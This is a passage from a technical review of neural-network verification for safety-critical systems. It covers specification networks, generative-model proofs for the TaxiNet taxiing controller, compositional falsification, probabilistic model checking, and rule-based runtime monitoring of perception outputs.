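The verifier translates each neuron of both networks into an arithmetic constraint, adds the negation of the property, and searches for an image that satisfies all of these constraints. The solver handles f and g together as one larger network.

The experiments used very small networks, most with three hidden layers of 10 to 35 neurons each, trained on handwritten digits and on traffic signs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. One property required f to give an image the right class whenever g recognised that class. The tool proved this for all the traffic-sign networks. On the digits it found counterexamples in every case but one, where it ran out of time. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution of the sign images made the property easier to satisfy.

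A specification network can also exclude unrealistic images from the verifier's search. For a property about the network's confidence on digits, the unrestricted search returned counterexamples that were mostly random noise. Xie and colleagues added an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce familiar images, and required the property only for images it could reproduce well. The counterexamples they show from the restricted search look far more like digits, which makes them more useful to an engineer.

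One obvious objection is that g itself is unproven. If g reports a stop sign where there is none, the verifier may return a counterexample that an engineer can inspect and dismiss. But if g misses a stop sign in fog, the property doesn't restrict what f does on that image, so the proof succeeds even if f accelerates. If g never reports a stop sign, the property is true of every f. Such a proof is therefore of little use without a separate measurement of how many stop signs g misses.

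Xie and colleagues answer that g need not come from the team whose network is being examined. They recommend that a team training its own g use different data, and preferably a different architecture, to avoid shared errors. They also suggest that researchers and companies could maintain public repositories of specification networks, and they published their own as a start. Regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could provide reference networks that set a minimum standard for products.

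This reply deals well with the conflict of interest. A manufacturer could no longer choose a g that misses the same signs as its own car, and many people could test the same reference network and publish its failures. But g still wouldn't define a stop sign. An error in the reference network would pass into every proof that relies on it, and manufacturers might train their products to agree with the network even where it is wrong. A regulator would have to keep testing and replacing the network, and each replacement would require new proofs.

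VNN-LIB, the format in which most tools receive their queries, originally allowed only one network per query. Users worked around this by merging networks into one file, so the file they verified was no longer the one they deployed. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that allows several networks, and every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a specification in this format. A query can also declare two copies of the same network, which suits properties that compare two runs, such as monotonicity. If a query's author lets the solver treat all numbers as exact, the proof may not hold for the deployed program, which rounds them.

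### Images generated from a state

Engineers would like Pre to describe the taxiing aircraft's position, but the network receives only images. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model the range of images a system might encounter. The usual substitute is a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images.

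*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* applies this idea to a runway. The generator receives the aircraft's offset p, its heading error θ and two more numbers that represent variations such as how visible the centre-line dashes are. It returns an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image, the format the controller's network expects. The researchers joined the two networks end to end, so the combined network has four inputs instead of 128, and Pre can be as simple as "p is between 5.0 and 5.2 metres".

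This makes it possible to prove properties of the aircraft's movement. The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated picture could cause. The equations of motion then gave the cells the aircraft could reach next. For example, an aircraft 5.0 to 5.2 metres off the line, with a heading error of 2.0 to 2.5 degrees and a speed of 5 metres per second, will be 5.17 to 5.42 metres off the line a second later. Repeating this step shows everywhere the aircraft could go.

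The runway's edges are 10 metres from its centre line. The proof showed that the aircraft stays on the runway wherever on it the aircraft starts, if the initial heading error is reasonably small. If the heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there. The analysis was inconclusive for an aircraft that starts near the edge and points outwards.

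The method loses precision at each step, for the same reason that the two-neuron example gave 13 instead of 10. It combines the largest heading error in a cell with the largest steering angle, even if no single state has both. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced this imprecision by treating several steps of the loop as one large network. In the taxiing problem, the older method's set of possible states was 175 per cent larger than theirs. In an emergency-braking problem with larger images, the older method could not prove any state safe, but theirs made an analysis possible.

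These guarantees cover only pictures that the generator can produce, so the 2021 study also measured what the generator misses. For each of 10,000 training pictures, a solver searched for the most similar picture that the generator could make. This exposed a bad generator that mostly produced views of the gaps between the centre-line dashes. For the generator used in the proof, even the worst match had the angle of the runway's edge only slightly wrong.

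This is better evidence about the second network than there usually is for a specification network, but it concerns only the training pictures. They came from a flight simulator and showed 200 metres of one runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof therefore gives no assurance about a real runway in rain. The researchers also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs because extreme values had produced flawed pictures in early results. This was reasonable, but it made the set of inputs covered by the proof partly a matter of judgement.

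### A characteriser near the output

A verifier may also be unable to handle the whole of a large camera network. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) examines a network from Audi that turns a camera image directly into the next point for the car to drive to. The researchers wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

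The researchers verified only the last layers, so the verifier didn't have to analyse the millions of neurons in the earlier ones. People labelled images according to whether the road bent to the right, and a small extra network, the characteriser, learned to predict these labels from the values of neurons near the output. The verifier then searched for neuron values at which the characteriser outputs "bends right" while the remaining layers output a command to steer far left. If no such values exist, no image can produce this failure, provided that the characteriser is always correct.

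The proof would fail if it had to cover every possible combination of neuron values, including the many that never occur on a road. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded the range of each neuron's values on the training images and restricted the proof to those ranges. If a neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6, the researchers assumed that they would always stay within that range. These ranges were often still too loose, so the researchers also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons' values.

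With these restrictions they proved that the network doesn't steer far left on a right-hand bend. They couldn't prove that it doesn't steer straight ahead on one, and they suspected a limitation of the network itself. Other properties didn't reach the proof stage. A characteriser for vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because the network discards such information before its last layers when it isn't needed to choose a path.

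The method leaves two assumptions to be checked in operation:

- The neuron values stay within the recorded range. A monitor can check this on every image and raise a warning when a value falls outside.
- The characteriser recognises every right-hand bend. The car can't check this by itself, because it would need to know the true shape of the road.

Cheng and colleagues relax the second assumption with a probability. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the characteriser misses it, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. This figure can make the guarantee look stronger than it is. Suppose 10 per cent of images show a right-hand bend and the characteriser misses 5 per cent of those. Then γ is 0.5 per cent and the guarantee holds with probability 99.5 per cent, although the proof does not cover 5 per cent of right-hand bends. The property concerns only these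 bends, so the 5 per cent is more informative.

VNN-LIB 2.0 allows conditions on neurons inside a network, so it can express such queries. Some researchers use patterns of neuron activity as the specifications themselves.

### Proving again during operation

Checking a network again whenever its weights change, as the first section described, can also help when its inputs leave the set X. Wei and Liu propose a new, smaller proof at each step. If Xₜ is the current set of inputs, fₜ the current network and Yₜ the set of acceptable outputs, the verifier shows that

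fₜ(x) is in Yₜ for every x in Xₜ

before the system uses the network's answer. If the proof fails, the system has to stop for repair, which Wei and Liu leave to future work.

They reuse earlier results to keep pace with the changes. Suppose the input range in the two-neuron example grows from [−5, 3] to [−6, 3]. The half from −1 to 3 is unchanged, so its result still holds. The other half now runs from −6 to −1 and gives outputs from 2 to 12, which is still acceptable. The verifier can also cover weight changes in advance. If it lets the weight −2 take any value from −2.1 to −1.9 over the original input range, the output bounds become 1.9 to 10.5 for the left half and 0 to 5.1 for the right half. Both are within the limits, so an update that keeps the weight in this range needs no new proof.

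Wei and Liu tested the approach on a network that predicts human movement for a robot. Reusing results cut the average computation time from 11.2 to 0.95 seconds when the input range shifted, from 11.6 to 0.43 seconds when all the weights changed, and from 11.4 to 0.12 seconds when only the last layer changed. But the share of the input set for which the proof succeeded also fell, by up to three percentage points. For an image classifier whose input slowly darkened, the time fell only from 64 to 37 seconds, which is far too long for a camera that takes a picture every second. Current tools should be faster, since many run on graphics processors.

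Another problem with the image experiment, which faster computers won't solve, is that it again used a pixel bound. At each step, the verifier checked whether pixel changes of up to 2/256 could alter the current picture's label. Repeating a proof during operation keeps it up to date but doesn't make its Pre and Post more meaningful.

VNN-LIB 2.0 also supports queries that compare two networks of the same structure, which can be used when a network's weights change. If the old network satisfied its specification with some margin, and the verifier shows that the new network's outputs never differ from the old ones by more than that margin, the new network satisfies the specification too. Roy and colleagues mention using such comparisons for retraining and for quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory. Declaring the shared structure lets a solver transfer bounds from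 one network to the other. The 2026 competition included 50 of these queries on ACAS Xu networks under the heading "isomorphic", the format's term for networks that share a structure. The comparison suits quantisation, which is meant to leave the network's behaviour unchanged, better than it suits a case like TaxiNet, which Fremont and colleagues retrained to change its behaviour.

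## The case for verifying the whole system around the component

The taxiing aircraft can recover from one bad estimate, but a run of small errors in the same direction can take it off the taxiway. Accuracy figures for the network don't distinguish these cases, and neither does a proof about its response to a single image. Some researchers therefore start from the whole control loop and ask how much the network has to get right for it to be safe.

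In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a NASA presentation to a meeting of the US Federal Aviation Administration, Neogi (2024) argues that a learned component's safety depends on the system that uses it. For example, a pedestrian detector that fails to detect people for half a second at a time may be acceptable in a warehouse robot that moves at walking pace, but not in a lorry on a motorway.

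Neogi concludes that engineers must check that the component meets its specification, that the assumptions about its environment hold, and that the two together imply the safety requirement. These assumptions include any behaviour by pilots or passengers that the safety argument depends on. Engineers need to check assumptions about the environment at design time and during operation. Much of this advice comes from a 2007 US National Research Council report on ordinary software, so it is not specific to machine learning.

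*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* describes a small network that estimates a simulated race car's position from 21 laser readings. With perfect estimates, the car's controller could drive any track safely. Failure meant hitting the edge of the track or running out of time. With the network's estimates, the worst-case probability of failure was 6.9 per cent over four right-hand bends and 33.8 per cent over four left-hand bends. The researchers suggest that a designer might accept this car on a clockwise circuit but should improve it before letting it drive an anticlockwise one.

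### Searching where the detector matters

The automatic braking system from the earlier discussion of specifications shows how an analysis of the whole system can direct the examination of a network. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, require that a car always stay more than 5 metres from the obstacle in front of it. Falsification means searching for a run that breaks the requirement. A search over every possible picture is hopeless, because a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million different values. The researchers therefore divide the search in two:

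1. They replace the image classifier with an imaginary one that is always right, and find the starting speeds and distances from which the car meets the requirement.
2. They repeat this with an imaginary classifier that is always wrong.
3. They keep the starting conditions that are safe with the perfect classifier but unsafe with the always-wrong one. They call this set the region of uncertainty.
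4. They generate pictures that belong to this region and look for ones that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. They simulate the complete system in those situations. If the car comes too close, they have found a counterexample. If it doesn't, they revise the region and search again.

To illustrate the region, suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the simulation lasts 4 seconds. With a perfect classifier, the car brakes at once and stops after 25 metres, while with an always-wrong classifier it never brakes and travels 80 metres.

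| Starting distance | Perfect classifier | Always-wrong classifier | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 m | too close | too close | A better classifier would not help |
| Between 30 m and 85 m | safe | too close | Search here for misclassified pictures |
| More than 85 m | safe | safe | A misclassification does no harm within the 4 seconds |

The table separates faults in the classifier from faults in the rest of the system. If a car starts 20 metres from the obstacle at this speed, the engineers need better brakes or a lower speed limit, and retraining the network would not help.

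The space of pictures to search must also be manageable. Dreossi and colleagues took a desert road with one car on it and varied only the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness, so three numbers between 0 and 1 describe each picture. They tested 1,000 evenly spread combinations on two well-known image networks, AlexNet and Inception-v3. AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane but miss cars in the middle of the road, which suggested a gap in its training data. For Inception-v3, the search found an isolated error surrounded by correct answers, which a coarser search could easily have missed.

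Step 5 picks out the misclassifications that are hazards. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) report one missed car that was too far away to matter and another that was close enough to threaten the safety distance. The journal version, by Seshia, Jha and Dreossi, adds that developers with limited computing power can save effort by making a network robust only to errors that matter to the system.

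The method has two weaknesses. First, it discards situations in which the always-wrong classifier is safe, on the expectation that a classifier with fewer errors will be safe there too. That expectation is reasonable for braking, because braking some of the time is no worse than never braking, but it is less obvious for steering, where alternating right and wrong answers could make a vehicle swing from side to side. Second, the method provides no assurance when it finds no counterexample. Dreossi and colleagues say that one cannot expect to prove the correctness of the complicated simulated systems they study. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, likewise say that falsification is very useful for debugging but that it is unclear how it could provide a guarantee.

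### Replacing the network with a table

A guarantee for the whole loop requires some model of the camera and the network, but a precise one is usually infeasible. Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced both with a table of error rates in their 2023 analysis of TaxiNet. The previous section's image generator served a similar purpose, but the verifier still had to analyse a network. The table's size depends only on the number of possible outputs, so a network with a billion parameters would be no harder to handle than a small one. The researchers also need access only to the network's outputs, not its weights.

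They began by dividing the aircraft's possible distances from the line, and its possible headings, into a few bands. The central distance band extends 1.6 metres either side of the line, and two more bands on each side end at 4.8 and 8 metres. For heading, "straight" means within about 11.7 degrees of the line, and "left" and "right" cover the rest up to 35 degrees. Beyond 8 metres or 35 degrees, the aircraft is in an error state.

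They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its answers in a confusion matrix. The one for heading is:

| True heading | Network's answer: straight | Network's answer: left | Network's answer: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

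Dividing each count by its row total gives an estimate of the probability of each answer. If C[s, e] is the number of images with true state s and answer e, then

α(s, e) = C[s, e] / (sum of row s)

and α takes the place of the camera and the network. An average accuracy of 70 per cent would have hidden how uneven the errors are. The network recognises nearly every aircraft that points left but only about half of those that point right. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect the position of the camera.

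Next they added a simplified controller, which goes straight, turns left or turns right depending on the two estimates, and a simplified aircraft, which moves from band to band. The result is a Markov chain, a model that jumps between a finite number of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. They gave this chain to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which is a program that computes the probability of reaching a given state. The question for the distance requirement is

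P = ? [ F (cte = −1) ]

where F means "eventually", cte is the cross-track error and −1 marks the error state. PRISM's answer is a probability instead of the yes or no of the classical question, and for a horizon of 30 steps it took less than 0.1 seconds.

The analysis also covers a version of the system with a run-time guard. The guard checks the values of certain neurons against rules that describe when TaxiNet tends to be wrong. If an image fails the check, the system takes another picture, and after ten failures in a row it aborts. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1 per cent) passed. On these, accuracy rose from 70 to 76 per cent for heading and from 62.4 to 65.8 per cent for distance.

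### Two wrong turns to the right

The improvement in accuracy affects the aircraft more than its modest size suggests. The published probabilities are enough to calculate by hand the risk of exceeding 35 degrees within two control steps. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. In the simplified model, one turn takes it into the neighbouring heading band, so it exceeds the limit only if it turns twice in the same direction.

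The most likely sequence leading to this begins when TaxiNet correctly estimates that the aircraft is on the line but wrongly estimates that it is pointing left. The controller turns right to compensate, which leaves the aircraft to the right of the line and pointing right. If TaxiNet then estimates again that the aircraft is on the line and pointing left, the controller turns right once more.

| Event | Without guard | With guard |
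|---|---|---|
| Centred aircraft: network answers "on the line" | 84.2% | 90.9% |
| Straight aircraft: network answers "left" | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| **Both, so the controller turns right** | 25.6% | 22.7% |
| Aircraft right of the line: network answers "on the line" | 33.9% | 36.9% |
| Aircraft pointing right: network answers "left" | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| **Both, so the controller turns right again** | 3.6% | 1.8% |
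| **This path** | 0.93% | 0.40% |
| **All paths** | 0.98% | 0.43% |

The other paths add little. The controller also turns right if the network classifies the aircraft as left of the line and pointing straight ahead or left. With these cases included, the probability of a first right turn is 26.6 per cent without the guard and 23.7 per cent with it. The probability of another right turn is 3.68 per cent without the guard and 1.81 per cent with it. Two left turns contribute about 0.0005 per cent without the guard, because the network almost never misclassifies an aircraft that points left.

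The guard therefore cuts the two-step risk by more than half, although it raises heading accuracy by only six percentage points. Most of the benefit comes from making one error, mistaking right for left, less than half as common. The guard makes another error slightly more common, in which the network judges an aircraft to the right of the line to be on it.

The aircraft needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway, usually a wrong turn to the right followed by two failures to correct it. The same kind of calculation gives this a probability of 0.91 per cent without the guard and 0.40 per cent with it.

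The guarded figures assume that an image eventually passes the check. They also depend on a table with misprints. One count appears as 2,984 where its row total implies 2,894, and the distance rows add up to 9,094 images instead of 9,125. Recalculating from the corrected counts changes the two-step heading risk only from 0.43 to 0.42 per cent.

The model's coarseness is a more serious limitation. A single command turns the simulated aircraft from "straight" to a heading of more than 11.7 degrees, while a real controller corrects a small error with a small steering angle. The percentages are useful for comparing designs and finding dangerous combinations of errors, but they don't predict how often a real aircraft would get into trouble.

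### How certain are the probabilities?

Each entry in the table is an estimate from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to turn the counts into confidence intervals for the final probability, at confidence levels from 95 to 99 per cent. The guarded system had narrower intervals and lower error probabilities. If an interval is too wide, developers can use the confusion matrix to see which positions have too few images and collect more.

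These intervals take a long time to compute. FACT could not compute them beyond a horizon of four steps within two hours, which allows the aircraft only three moves in the published model. At 5 metres per second and one picture per second, as in the taxiing simulation described earlier, it would travel 15 metres. PRISM easily computed the probability for 30 steps, so for most of a taxiing run the researchers have a probability but no interval around it.

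To get even the four-step result, the researchers had to leave out every transition that never appeared in the data, such as the network answering "right" for an aircraft that points left. None of the 2,101 images of such aircraft produced this error, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. On a shorter horizon, where FACT could analyse the model both with and without these transitions, including them hardly changed the interval for the heading requirement. The effect on longer runs is unknown. The researchers note that a formal proof about the network could rule such transitions out, which would be a good use of the methods in the previous section.

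### The objection from representative data

A confidence interval accounts for the limited number of images but doesn't correct for unrepresentative ones. The TaxiNet analysis assumes that the images are independent samples from the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that these conditions don't change over time. If an airport has more fog than the data set, every number in the table may be wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues state both assumptions and call relaxing them challenging but important.

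Errors in the Markov chain are also independent, so after misreading one picture, TaxiNet has the usual chance of reading the next one correctly. But a low sun or a wet surface will probably still be there a second later, and the dangerous path above consists of the same mistake made twice. The guard's retries raise a similar problem. With a failure rate of 17.9 per cent and independent pictures, the probability of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million, but fog could make all ten fail together.

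The 2025 extension by Păsăreanu and four colleagues, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, therefore builds a separate table for each environment condition. The researchers split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets. Heading accuracy was 91 per cent on the bright images and 54 per cent on the dark ones.

The published excerpts of the two matrices show where the mistaken right turns come from. For an aircraft on the line and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet classified both bands correctly on 964 bright images and wrongly output "left" on 44. On dark images, it classified both correctly 499 times and output "left" 621 times. The first mistake on the dangerous path is therefore likely when an aircraft taxis in the dark.

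A scenario consists of one condition and a number of time steps, here 20. For each starting position, the researchers use PRISM to compute the probability b of reaching an error state during the scenario and a matrix A with the probabilities of ending in each other position. They can then chain scenarios with simple matrix arithmetic. For a bright scenario followed by a dark one, the error probabilities are

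b(bright, then dark) = b(bright) + A(bright) · b(dark)

which adds the failures in the light to the failures in the dark of aircraft that got through the first part. The table gives the results for two scenarios in a row, with an aircraft that starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90 per cent. The "mixed" row pools all the images, as the 2023 analysis did.

| Light | Worst-case probability of an error |
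|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed throughout | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is about ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. It describes an aircraft flying in light that changes at random at every step, so the aircraft often gets a bright image in time to correct an error made in the dark. These results strongly support the objection to the original analysis. They also show that the method can be used to address part of that objection, because sorting the same images produced a much more informative result.

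Designers often don't know the order of the scenarios in advance. The researchers therefore look for a condition on the aircraft's likely positions that holds before and after every scenario. If each scenario that starts under this condition has an error probability of at most ε, then k scenarios in any order have an error probability of at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For bright scenarios only, the authors could take ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 9.6 per cent after ten scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, they needed ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 52 per cent after two scenarios and 84 per cent after five. The bound for mixed scenarios is valid, but its only practical use is as a reason not to operate this version of TaxiNet after sunset. The authors advise readers not to take the high percentages too literally, because the models are so simplified.

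Splitting the data weakens the original assumption but does not remove it. An expert still has to list the relevant conditions and supply representative images for each, and the error rates must stay constant within each condition. The researchers leave gradual changes, such as the shift from bright to dark at dusk, to future work. Still, it is much easier for an airport engineer to judge whether a set of images represents a clear morning than whether it represents all future operation, and the engineer can also see which conditions are missing. A later section covers deployment, including whether the figures carry over to a new airport.

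### From a requirement to a contract

To determine whether the aircraft is in danger at this moment, the system requirement must be turned into a condition that a program can check while the system runs. A probability computed at design time is not enough. Such a condition can be derived using contracts, which pair an assumption about what a component receives with a guarantee about what it then does.

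Păsăreanu and colleagues, in their 2018 paper, use a car that must stop at a red light. The system-level requirement is

always (the light is red ⇒ within 3 seconds the speed is 0)

and they divide it between the parts of the car. The brakes and the vehicle get the contract

always (the network answers "red" ⇒ within 3 seconds the speed is 0)

while the network has to answer "red" whenever the light is red. If both parts do what their contracts require, the car meets the requirement. Engineers can prove the contract for the brakes with established tools, and because it mentions only the network's answer, the proof survives any retraining of the network.

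Writing a contract for the network again requires defining what counts as an image of a red light. Instead of a definition, the researchers use regions around groups of similar training examples. In each region, a verifier tries to prove that the network always gives the same, correct answer. They had earlier tried this on ACAS Xu and proved 177 regions safe, though for 52 of them the proof ruled out only particular wrong answers. In one region, the network always advises "clear of conflict". That region contains every input whose five scaled measurements differ from (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) by at most 0.28 in total.

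This is easy to check during operation. An input of (0.25, 0.30, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40) differs from the centre by 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.07 = 0.18, so the proof covers it. If an input lies outside all the regions, a run-time guard can trigger a fail-safe action. The idea suits ACAS Xu, which takes five physical measurements, better than it suits a camera. Closeness between images is measured on their pixel values, and a new view of a red light may be far from every view in the training data. The guard would then stop the car at many lights that the network recognises correctly. The 2018 paper presents the traffic-light example as an illustration and reports no experiment on it.

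Another approach ignores the network's inputs and puts the condition on its outputs. The simplified TaxiNet model is small enough to derive such a condition by hand. An aircraft that already points right exceeds 35 degrees if it turns right again, and the controller turns right for exactly five pairs of estimates:

- on the line and pointing left
- slightly left of the line and pointing straight
- slightly left of the line and pointing left
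- far left of the line and pointing straight
- far left of the line and pointing left

The aircraft therefore meets the heading requirement if the network never returns one of these pairs while the aircraft points right, or one of the five mirror-image pairs while it points left. This condition is much weaker than requiring the network to be accurate. For example, the network can still classify an aircraft that points right as straight and on the line, because the controller then doesn't turn. The condition also applies to any network that replaces TaxiNet.

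The condition still mentions the true heading, which an onboard monitor has no access to. In the model, the monitor can infer the heading because the aircraft starts centred and straight, the estimates determine the commands, and each command has only one possible outcome. For example, after a single right turn, the monitor can infer that the aircraft points right and reject the next pair of estimates if the condition forbids it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) combines a probabilistic model of TaxiNet with a safety monitor that reads only the network's distance and heading estimates, which also makes it possible to compute how often the network would break the condition.

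Real aircraft are less predictable. Wind, a slippery surface or uneven tyres can make the same command turn the aircraft by different amounts, so a monitor that calculates the heading only from the commands will gradually become less accurate. Designers use a camera because they can't rely on such a calculation for long. The monitor could allow for the uncertainty by checking against every heading the aircraft might have, but it would then reject more and more correct estimates.

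The computer scientist Sayan Mitra and his colleagues have developed "perception contracts" for landing aircraft by camera and for keeping groups of drones in formation. According to the 2025 TaxiNet study, contracts of this kind ensure safety if the network meets its obligations but give no measure of safety if it doesn't. This matters because nearly all learned components occasionally break their obligations. The table of error rates, by contrast, measures the risk of a whole run but can't be used to tell whether the current estimate is wrong.

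Neogi thinks current methods don't let engineers reason about a system containing learned components solely from the properties of its parts. The contract proofs do this, but for models in which somebody has already listed all the ways the parts can affect each other. Neogi recommends starting with functions whose answers can be checked by other means and whose errors can be corrected in time.

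## The case for checking perception outputs against written rules

The condition derived for TaxiNet in the previous section depends on the aircraft's true heading, which no program on board can read. Supporters of written rules avoid this problem by using only what the perception system reports. Experts can turn what they know about how cars, pedestrians and aircraft behave into rules about objects, time and space. A monitor then checks every new frame of output against the rules. It needs no access to the network, so it also works for a detector that a car maker has bought from a supplier.

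In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues describe a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Different sensors on an Uber test vehicle had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not settle on one class of object, so the vehicle could not predict the pedestrian's path. An accuracy score for single frames doesn't reveal this fault, because it doesn't compare one frame with the next. A written rule can reveal it by requiring the system to assign a class to every new object within 1 second and keep that class until the object disappears.

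### Rules about objects that come and go

Signal temporal logic works on a fixed list of measurements, such as an aircraft's distance from a line, but the number of objects in a street scene can change from one frame to the next. For each frame, a detector returns a list of objects, each with a class, a confidence and a bounding box (the rectangle that encloses the object in the image). A tracker adds an identifier to each object, which should stay the same from frame to frame.

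Dokhanchi and colleagues designed Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) for such lists in 2018. Hekmatnejad and colleagues explain that it adds quantifiers, "for every object in this frame" and "there is an object in this frame", and functions that look up an object's class C, its confidence P or the coordinates of its box. A formula can also store the time of a frame in a variable and refer back to it later. For example, "there is a car now, and the detector's confidence in it will exceed 0.9 within 1.5 seconds" becomes

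there is an object a at time x: C(a) = car and eventually (time − x ≤ 1.5 and P(a) > 0.9)

TQTL can also compare the same object at two moments. Under one published rule, confidence in an object must not fall by more than a tenth within 2 seconds unless the camera's frame rate has dropped.

TQTL can't relate boxes to each other, so it can't express that one object hides another. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore developed Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which treats each box as a set of points. A formula can intersect or join these sets, within one frame or across several, and compare their areas. For instance, an engineer can require that a car's box overlap its own earlier position by at least 10 per cent of its area over the next three frames. This checks that the frame rate is high enough and that objects don't jump across the picture.

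Such jumps occur in practice. Hekmatnejad and colleagues list a detector's output for six frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. The left edge of pedestrian 3 moves from pixel 522 to pixel 877 in 0.04 seconds, too far for any pedestrian to move in that time. The coordinates show that the number 3 has passed to another person, who was pedestrian 4 in the previous frame. Two frames into the recording, an object's class changes from cyclist to pedestrian, which breaks the rule about stable classes.

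The swapped number is also a problem for the rules themselves, because most of them assume that each object keeps the same identifier. If the tracker can't guarantee this, engineers can treat overlapping boxes of the same class in different frames as the same object, but this makes the formulas longer and the match less certain.

### One rule on four frames

Suppose an expert writes this rule: a car detected with high confidence does not vanish in the next frame unless it was at the image edge. To make it precise, we take "high confidence" to mean above 0.8 and "at the edge" to mean within 50 pixels of it:

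always, for every object a: if C(a) = car and P(a) > 0.8 and a is more than 50 pixels from every edge, then in the next frame there is an object b with b = a

The invented trace below is for a camera image 1,000 pixels wide. Each entry gives the left and right edges of a box. Every box has a confidence above 0.8, and all are at the same height, well away from the top and bottom of the image.

| Frame | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Lorry 4 | Verdict on the rule |
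|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400–520 | 15–120 | 620–700 | 880–1,000 | inconclusive |
| 1 | 405–530 | missing | 622–702 | 790–930 | inconclusive |
| 2 | missing | missing | 624–704 | 700–840 | false |
| 3 | 412–545 | missing | missing | 610–750 | false |

Car 2 was 15 pixels from the left edge in frame 0, so the rule allows it to leave. Car 1 was far from every edge in frame 1, so its absence from frame 2 breaks the rule, and no later frame can change the verdict. A practical monitor would keep listing breaches and add car 3 in frame 3.

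The breach for car 3 is a false alarm, because the lorry has driven in front of it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues have a similar rule for any object, but they make an exception if the vanished object's last box overlaps another object's box in the same frame or the next. The lorry's box in frame 2 starts at pixel 700 and car 3's last box ends at pixel 704, so the exception applies. No box comes near car 1, so that breach remains. The original rule needs only TQTL, but the exception needs the set operations of STPL.

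Real cars don't vanish, so a monitor that read the ground truth would never report a breach of this rule, provided that the rule's exceptions were complete. A breach in the detector's output therefore means that the detector or the tracker was wrong in at least one frame, but it doesn't show which frame. The detector may have missed car 1 in frame 2 or invented it in frames 0 and 1, and the car's return in frame 3 makes a miss more likely. A real car can, however, violate a safety requirement such as "always stay 5 metres from the car in front", so a reported violation of that requirement may come from dangerous driving or a bad estimate.

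Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran their version of the rule on KITTI's own labels, which researchers use as ground truth. They found inconsistencies among the cars labelled "largely occluded" in 17 of the 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 images, the monitor found three inconsistent labels in less than 2 seconds. Rules of this kind are therefore also useful before deployment, for finding labelling mistakes that affect a detector's measured accuracy.

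Checking can be slow because, in the worst case, computing time grows with the number of objects raised to the power of the number of nested quantifiers. The rule about vanishing objects has three nested quantifiers, so doubling the number of objects should make checking take about eight times as long. On 25 artificial frames, the time rose from 2.4 seconds with 20 objects per frame to 20 seconds with 40.

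Those figures are for recorded data. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor that checks formulas in TQTL and its spatial extensions while the system runs. The monitor has been connected to a driving simulator and to ROS, a common software platform for robots. Using a simpler language can also save time. *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (2024) uses expressions that describe patterns to look for in a stream of frames. According to Hekmatnejad and colleagues, the first version left out quantifiers over object data so that it could run in real time.

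### Model assertions

Many engineers would rather write a short program than learn a temporal logic. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) let them write each rule as an ordinary Python function. The function takes recent inputs and outputs and returns 0 if it finds nothing wrong, or a higher number for more serious errors. The researchers borrowed the idea from software assertions, which are checks that programmers place in their code. None of their six rules needed more than 60 lines, including shared code.

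The researchers collected the rules from people who used the models. Cardiology guidelines, for example, require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. A network that switches to this diagnosis and back within 30 seconds must therefore have made a mistake. For each rule, the researchers inspected 50 randomly chosen examples that it had flagged.

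| Data | Rule | Flagged examples with a model error |
|---|---|---|
| Faces in television news | A face that stays in place within a scene keeps its identity, gender and hair colour | 100% |
| Street video at night | A vehicle does not disappear and quickly return | 96% |
| Street video at night | A vehicle does not appear only for a moment | 88% |
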